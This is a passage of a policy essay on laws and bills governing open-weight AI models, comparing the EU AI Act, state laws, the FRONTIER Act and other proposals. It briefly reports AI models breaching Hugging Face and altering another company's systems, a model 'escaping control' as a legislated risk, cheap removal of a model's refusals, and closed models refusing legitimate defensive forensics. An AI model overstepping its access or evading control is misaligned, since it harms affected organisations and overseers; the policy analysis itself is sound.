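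They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, later training, design, tools or form of release. A legislature could adopt that rule almost unchanged, and it would have required new tests for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The zones themselves are harder to put into law. A company can set its own policy by overall judgment, but if it faces a penalty, it needs to know where yellow becomes red. Because the zones depend partly on society's defences, publishing the same model could also be lawful in one year and unlawful in another. A statute would need to name the tests and give someone the power to update the scores. This raises the delegation problem again, with more at stake, because the official who sets the scores would decide which models the public may have.

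A lower threshold would also put open-weight developers at a disadvantage against closed developers with equally capable models. Tse and colleagues accept that open release has large benefits, including for defenders, and suggest that the thresholds might rise over time if the open-weight community works to find threats. They don't estimate how large the gap between the two thresholds should be. The gap should depend on how much harm a closed developer's controls prevent, and the Addis Ababa hacker's success with two closed models suggests that these controls sometimes prevent very little.

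## What do current laws and bills require of open-weight developers?

Laws in force in the European Union and the United States require the developers of large models to assess risks, publish documents about them and report serious incidents. No law in force in either place requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Only the EU's law has a threshold low enough to cover a Llama that Meta has released. Several bills and drafts in the US Congress would let the government stop a release. The most detailed applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is probably more than any open-weight model of 2026 has used.

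The strongest open-weight models come from China, whose main rules on generative AI date from 2023. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that those rules cover both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A foreign law may therefore be the first to require Chinese developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model must have taken at least about 10²³ operations to train to qualify, so even the largest version of the first Llama would count. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

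Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives developers of ordinary general-purpose models four duties: keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption for open-source models removes only the first two. The Act does not require safety testing of ordinary models, so the exemption does not waive it.

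Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. To qualify, a model's licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. Companies that make more than $20 million a month need a separate licence for Muse Spark Open, so Meta probably cannot claim the exemption for it.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. This matters for open weights because GLM-5.2 is much more capable than the Llama models of 2024 but falls below the threshold, at an estimated 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

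Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold, and Muse Spark Open would reach it with

10²⁵ / (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹³

or about 40 trillion training tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. It could therefore easily be above the EU's threshold, though it is very unlikely to be above the American ones.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet the threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for open-weight developers as for others.

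A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Özcan and colleagues write that it acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models. This approach is sensible but limited. No known safeguard survives determined fine-tuning, so warnings to honest users may be the most durable of the three measures. The French open-weight developer Mistral reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta declined to sign it in July 2025.

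The duty to report incidents suits open-weight models poorly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, which are finished products, rather than the models inside them. The Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, but LawAI notes that neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding. More fundamentally, an open-weight developer may never learn what someone did with a private copy.

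Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only what it changed. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly $13 million at mid-2024 prices. Stripping Llama 2's refusals cost $200, which at those prices would buy about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/60,000 of that threshold. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model therefore has no duties as its developer, and the only assessment the Act requires is the original developer's before release.

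The Commission alone enforces these rules, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. A recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so the Commission would need to act before publication, and the duty to notify gives it some chance to do so. A developer knows well before a model is finished that its planned training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission should learn of the model months before anyone can download it.

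### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, dropped the $100 million cost test, and left out the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. A developer must publish a report on any model above the threshold by the time it deploys the model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments in the report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

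Under SB 53, publishing weights counts as deployment because the term covers making a model available for others to modify or copy. But SB 53 requires disclosure, not a particular level of safety. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft required a developer whose release would pose a catastrophic risk to explain why it was going ahead.

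The final law requires reports only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the draft would also have covered a large developer's smaller models. A company like Meta may therefore have to publish a framework because it has a large closed model, but not have to report on a smaller model whose weights it releases.

The final law also weakened the yearly review of definitions. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes for the legislature to adopt, starting by 1 January 2027, instead of the attorney general making them directly. If the department concludes that capable open-weight models are falling below the threshold, the law will not cover those models until the legislature passes another bill.

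New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and will have a dedicated office to oversee developers.

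Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Based on available compute estimates, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and every Llama model fall below the California and New York thresholds.

### An exemption for open-source software

California has also changed a law because it did not fit open development, though that law concerns children's ages, not dangerous AI. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many versions of Linux have no central accounts and that volunteers maintain some of them. After developers objected, legislators revised the rules in 2026 so that the definition of "operating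 system provider" excludes anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

Slater concludes from this that open projects should not be exempt from regulation, but that their obligations should match what they know and control, and that lawmakers should not broadly require them to monitor what users do. For open-weight models, this principle fairly clearly supports a duty to test before release but not a duty to police copies, because a developer controls its model completely until publication and hardly at all afterwards.

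Copying the exemption into a law on catastrophic risk would be a mistake, because the law would then leave out models released under a permissive licence, and nobody can reverse those releases. An age rule can still work with the exemption, through companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which control most people's devices.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a national, risk-based framework that requires more of larger developers.

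| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
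| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Have a federally licensed outside organisation assess its safety work at least every six months |

The two financial conditions take effect only when a developer meets both. An open-weight developer that spent $5 billion from investors and gave its models away could have revenue below $50 million, and would then have only the duties in the first row.

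The bill has no exemption for open weights. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", provided that the change calls for a new risk assessment. So a company that sold access to a covered model and published the weights three months later would have to file a second report. This is an improvement on a rule that requires only one assessment per model, since developers such as Zhipu, Moonshot and Meta have all offered models as a service before publishing the weights.

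The bill is weak on timing because it lets the developer publish its report "concurrently with" the release, so officials could learn of a danger on the day that people start downloading the model. Unlike SB 1047, the bill also doesn't explicitly tell developers to test an altered copy. That duty may be implicit, because developers have to assess the risk of deployment, which includes making a model available for modification. The new Under Secretary of Commerce who would write the regulations could make the duty explicit for large developers.

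For very large developers, the outside organisation judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This wording would resolve the worry of SB 1047's critics that courts would ignore an open model's benefits. But the bill does not itself forbid the release of a model that fails the test. The developer must describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the assessment is published with redactions. The bill leaves regulations to determine when corrective action is compulsory.

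#### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those that involve a weapon built with the model's help, a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful oversight, or the model escaping control.

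The word "imminent" could be hard to apply in a dispute over open weights. Publishing dangerous weights immediately creates a lasting risk, even if no attack is planned for months. The bill's definition helps the government because it requires a "present or impending" risk, not an impending disaster. A developer would probably still argue that the risk isn't imminent until someone plans an attack.

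An order against a release would run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
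3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes all 30, there are five days left to issue a final order.
4. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, DC, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

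The first two stages together allow a delay of up to 135 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro took roughly that long to match Mythos 5 on network attacks, so even one unrenewed order could give defenders a useful amount of time. A provisional order can take effect in one day, which is fast enough to fit between a model's launch as a service and the publication of its weights. Moonshot left up to eleven days between the two for Kimi K3. But on the estimates above, Kimi K3 used at most about a fifth of the bill's compute threshold, so the Secretary could not have issued the order.

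An order has less reach once a model's weights are published. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists fines of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal penalties for wilful violations. An order would cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A website that kept hosting the developer's official download page after learning of the order might be bound, but a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was fine-tuning them alone probably would not be.

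#### Who counts as the developer of a copy?

The bill is less clear about whether such a stranger has any duties. The count of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a student fine-tunes somebody else's covered model on a laptop, the resulting model arguably took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which would make the student a frontier developer who owed the public a report. The more natural reading counts only the student's own computing, but then nobody has duties specific to the altered copy. SB 53 has almost the same wording, and so the same problem.

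The list of critical safety incidents also includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, by which the drafters probably meant tampering by hackers inside a company's systems. But Meta's licence makes users accept a policy on permitted uses. If somebody removes a model's safeguards in breach of such a policy, the change might count as unauthorised, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it after finding out. People have already uploaded thousands of open-weight models with disabled safeguards, so developers could have to file many reports. A developer whose licence allowed every modification would avoid this duty, which gives developers a reason to drop the restriction.

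Under the bill, information does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to an earlier one, large or small, that gives the same answer. This is better than SB 1047, which allowed comparisons with models too small for it to cover. However, the bill's definition of help with weapons covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and it doesn't exclude foundation models as a public source. A developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available, which would bring back a baseline that moves with each new release.

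#### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The bill also instructs the Under Secretary to account for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do. Dangerous open-weight models that need fewer than 10²⁶ operations would remain outside the law until Congress amended it.

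States could not fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office writes that this ban is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but its text refers to "an AI model", not just to models above 10²⁶ operations. California, for example, could not require the developer of a model like Kimi K3 to publish its risk assessments, even though federal law would not require it to do so.

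A state could not require developers to get certification or other approval before releasing a model, because that is on the list of things states may not do. It might still be able to ban the release of dangerous models outright, since the list doesn't include such a ban. Victims of an attack could still sue under ordinary negligence law because it doesn't single out AI developers.

The most disputed part of the proposal is preemption, the overriding of state law. FRONTIER grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, whose main duties largely mirrored those in the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. The argument for a single national rule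 is that developers would not have to follow several slightly different ones, but this argument is weaker for models the federal law does not cover.

### Other federal proposals

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that a House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The bill followed a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model. A kill switch suits cases like that, where one company runs the model on its own machines. For open weights, the useful part of such a power is the authority to restrict a model before publication.

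In the Senate, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce a bill within days. Four days later no text was public, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised what Reuters had learned about it. The negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft had two main parts:

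- Developers would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed how much power to give the government or who would run the safety tests. The draft would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the final text follows that description, it will cover closed models first and open-weight models only if they fully catch up. It would not cover an open-weight model that trails by five months, although that model may be able to do what alarmed people about the leading model five months earlier.

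A duty of care would also revive the SB 1047 dispute about whether a careful developer could ever publish a model that is dangerous without its safeguards. The senators could prevent much litigation by stating whether they intend to prohibit publishing such models.

Safety and consumer groups wanted stricter rules. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for mandatory standards set by the government rather than companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047. The letter contains no separate request about open weights.

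#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating a draft AI safety bill among members of Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. These limits mirror California's laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

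The draft differs from FRONTIER more in its procedure than in its definition of risk. The Commerce Department could not block a model itself and would have to persuade a federal court to do so. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

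That imbalance would matter a great deal in a case about open weights, because thousands of people who want to use a free model can describe what they would lose, while the potential victims of an attack are unknown. The department would also have to assemble a detailed case before the developer published the weights, and might have only days to do it.

One reason to involve a court is that an official who can stop a model alone could do so for political reasons, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". FRONTIER addresses this risk instead by letting the government act first and limiting how long each order lasts. The choice between the two approaches is fairly balanced for a closed model, because a court that rules a month late can still have it switched off. But a ruling is of little use once a model's weights have been published, so the argument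 for acting first is much stronger for open-weight models.

The two proposals also differ over who checks the developers. Both would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. FRONTIER would license evaluators that assess the largest companies, while Anthropic's draft would have evaluators register with the department and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. He credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on companies' security and on models that escape containment, but neither does much about weights that a developer publishes on purpose.

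An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June. After the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording. The leaked draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

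#### The SAFE AI Act

The newest proposal is an outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November. Beyer said that they were still seeking advice on the bill's text. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks on developers' work, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The clearest difference from FRONTIER is that states could adopt stronger rules, since Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". A state could therefore cover open-weight models that the federal threshold missed.

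The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office mentions neither a licence requirement for publishing weights nor liability for fine-tuned copies. Either would be a major change for open-weight developers.

### Who would pay for harm done by a copy?

Neither the laws in force nor FRONTIER makes the original developer automatically liable for what a derivative model does. They set duties that apply before release and leave compensation to ordinary law, under which a victim would usually have to prove that the developer was careless or the product was defective.

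The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill that takes the opposite approach. A developer that released weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or derivative model, for five years after release. Strict liability means the victim would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The victim could recover the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain, and the developers would then divide the cost by how much each contributed to the harm.

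This resembles the liability that Gopal and colleagues proposed after their Llama 2 experiment. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to find out which tests and safeguards are good enough, so the law doesn't have to specify them in advance. The weights can still be used after the five-year limit, but the limit makes the risk easier to insure, and a five-year-old model is likely to add little to what newer ones can do.

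The objections to SB 1047's penalties apply more strongly to this rule, because it would make a developer liable even for harm caused by a criminal who spent years removing the model's safeguards, and no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The rule could supplement a test before release but would be a poor replacement for one.

### The laws and proposals compared

| Text and status | Models covered | Before release | Derivative models | Can anyone block release? |
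|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force; Commission can fine developers since August 2026) | General-purpose models, with safety duties above 10²⁵ operations or if the Commission designates the model | Above that level: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks | Whoever modifies a model answers for the changes if they use more than a third of the original compute | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but prior approval is not required |
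| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the day of release; developers with revenue above $500 million also need a risk framework | No clear rule for cheap fine-tuning | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (pending in the House) | Above 10²⁶ operations; officials can only raise the figure | Publish a report by the day of release; larger developers also face audits or outside assessment | Emergency orders cover altered copies, but probably do not bind independent users | Yes, the Commerce Secretary, for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 |
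| House "kill switch" bill (July 2026) | "Risky" models | No duty reported | No rule reported | Yes, the government could shut down or restrict a model |
| Senate draft (as reported in September 2026) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | No rule reported | Yes, the government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked October 2026) | Frontier models | Periodic checks by registered evaluators | No rule reported | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
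| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | Frontier models | Safety framework and outside checks | No rule announced | Yes, in a serious and immediate danger |

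## Would restricting open release work, and what would it cost?

A law can stop a developer within its jurisdiction from publishing a model and make published weights harder to find and run, but it can't delete the copies people already have. The strongest open-weight models come from China, where American and European regulators have little direct power. Restrictions would also take a useful tool away from the many people who download models for ordinary reasons.

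### What people would lose

The clearest evidence is on cost. Airbnb has said that it relies on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of American models because Qwen is "fast and cheap", according to an April letter to the company from the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026). Airbnb's Qwen assistant runs on American servers and handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer for it (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) says such models are cheap because any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, and competition among these companies pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

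Open-weight models make businesses less dependent on suppliers, a benefit that was more theoretical until June 2026. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, which would not have interrupted a business running a downloaded model.

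People who run a model on their own machines also don't have to send their data to anyone. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as essential to activists fighting authoritarian governments. These activists have obvious reasons to avoid a service that keeps records. The same privacy protects criminals, and any rule that lets a developer monitor criminals also lets it monitor activists.

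Some uses need a model that runs on the device itself. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait the few tens of milliseconds it takes to query a distant data centre. But a model small enough for a drone is unlikely to come near any sensible danger threshold, so a well-drawn law would preserve this benefit.

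Research is more vulnerable to restrictions on open release. Most of the work on durable safeguards required weights that scientists could alter, and Irregular could run its own copy of Kimi K3 for its hacking tests. Closed developers give some researchers access, but they decide who gets it and on what terms.

Restricting open release could make it harder to defend against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's investigators first tried two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable. Brookings quotes their account that the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated "reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". The investigators made progress only after switching to a compressed version of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Closed developers can relax their safeguards for vetted defenders, but a company under attack may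 not have time to apply.

### Is concentrated AI more dangerous than widespread AI?

Zuckerberg's broadest argument for openness is that it keeps any one actor from gaining too much power. In the 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said he worried more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", whether a hostile government or a company, than about AI being widespread. He asked listeners to imagine someone who travels back a year or two knowing every security hole found since. That person could break into nearly any system, and a very intelligent AI might give its only owner a similar advantage. He argued that if everyone has comparable AI, everyone's systems improve together and keep each other in check.

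Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic alone had Mythos Preview and knew of thousands of unrepaired flaws. It chose to share the model with defenders, but nothing about the technology forced it to. Zuckerberg's worry is therefore reasonable, but open release only partly addresses it because companies tend to keep their best models closed. Meta, for example, published Muse Spark Open but kept Muse Wonder closed. An open-weight model several months behind the best closed model limits the lead of the closed model's owner but doesn't remove it, and a hospital that downloads the open model still lacks that company's data centres.

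Whether wide access is safer also depends on how often defences work. Suppose that one institution controls a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and that there is a 1 per cent chance it will abuse it. Alternatively, a million people have the model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting the same thing. If a share s of attempts succeeds, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

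1 − (1 − s / 10⁶)^(10⁶) ≈ 1 − e^(−s)

If defences stop 999 attempts in 1,000, that chance is 0.1 per cent, and wide access is ten times safer than a single owner. If they stop only half, it is 39 per cent, and wide access is far more dangerous. The risks are equal when defences stop about 99 attempts in 100. These numbers are invented, and a single owner might do more damage than a lone attacker, but Zuckerberg's conclusion holds only if defences are very good.

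Well-maintained software might meet that standard against catastrophic attacks. Biological defenses are unlikely to meet it soon because vaccines take so long to develop and distribute, a worry that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised in July 2026. For dangers of that kind, courts, audits and competition law seem better ways to restrain a powerful institution than giving its model to everyone.

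### The dispute of July 2026

The argument became a public dispute after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and reports spread that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Two days later, much of the industry published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Slater counts Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations among the signatories.

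The letter on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page concedes that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories nonetheless oppose "premature restrictions". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they are able to inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools.

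Many signatories had money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. DoorDash, another signatory, was using Chinese models. Closed developers had a financial interest in restrictions, since rules on open models burden their cheapest competitors. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after news coverage had focused on their absence, which left Anthropic as the conspicuous exception.

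Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and wanted tests to settle the question.

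Critics thought this amounted to a ban. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick wrote that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." He considered its complaint about distillation especially hypocritical because it had paid a large settlement over pirated books. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, made a related objection that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies.

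Applying the same test to open and closed models could work like a ban on open release, as SB 1047 would have for the most dangerous models. An open-weight model with a dangerous skill would fail, while a closed model with the same skill might pass because its developer can monitor users. For less capable models, the test would only add to developers' costs.

The number of models Amodei's proposal would stop depends on where the limit is set. A limit set at Mythos Preview's skill at network attacks would probably have stopped Kimi K3.1 Pro, but one set at breaking into Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, would have stopped no open-weight model tested so far. Amodei named no limit, so neither his critics nor his supporters could know how much he was proposing to stop. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* called the position defensible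 in principle. That seems right, but whether it was fair in practice would depend on the pass mark and the cost of the tests.

For a time, the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, August 2026). MacCarthy thought this made no sense. Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test while it was closed, and he saw Meta's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 as no reason to test that version less. Testing an altered copy of an open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, answers the objection that testing is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards.

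### Would users switch to Chinese models?

The most common practical objection to restricting American developers is that their users would download Chinese models instead. Many users have already done so without any such restriction. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) reported on 20 November that American businesses "from Silicon Valley startups to Fortune 500 companies" were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models were already widely used, but that much of the use was hard to track. Their three case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

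The three companies, which the committees themselves call illustrative, show why some American businesses use Chinese models, but not what share of American business relies on them. The committees found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price the market wants. If a law removed the open American models, customers like these would have little reason to pay for a closed American one. But Lambert found that Western open models attract far more users than comparable Chinese ones, which suggests that some customers would come back if the West published better models. For this reason, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to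 give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with similar aims, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The committee chairs compared the trend to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argued that models could be worse, because people can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. The comparison is weaker in other respects, since Airbnb's models run on American infrastructure and swapping models is often easier than rebuilding a radio tower, though the chairs warned that replacing a heavily adapted model can take months.

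Depending on free Chinese releases is also risky because they may not stay free. The chairs noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The safety risk depends on the most dangerous model an attacker can get, wherever it comes from. Blocking an American model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would hurt users a good deal but hinder attackers very little, since they could use Kimi instead. If the American model would be the first open one to reach a dangerous level, blocking it would delay attackers' access to that capability until a foreign developer caught up. Displacement is therefore a strong argument against restricting models that trail the open frontier, but a fairly weak one against restricting a model that would advance it.

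If a law covered only domestic developers, attackers could still use foreign models. According to public reports that the chairs cite, the attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### Where a law can act

Between training and use, a model passes through several hands, and a law could act on any of them.

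| Where the law acts | What it can do | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Require tests, or delay or forbid publication | None |
| Hosting sites | Make them remove the weights and altered versions | Copies keep working, but new users find it harder to get one |
| Cloud providers | Make them refuse to run a named model | Stops use on those clouds, if the provider recognises the model |
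| Public purchasing | Keep the model out of government work | Ends use by agencies and contractors that comply |
| Export controls on weights | Require a licence before weights leave the country | None |
| Chip controls | Slow the training of later models abroad | Little or none |

Restricting developers is the only way to prevent the first copy of a model from spreading. But an American rule has little power over Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu unless they want to do business in the United States.

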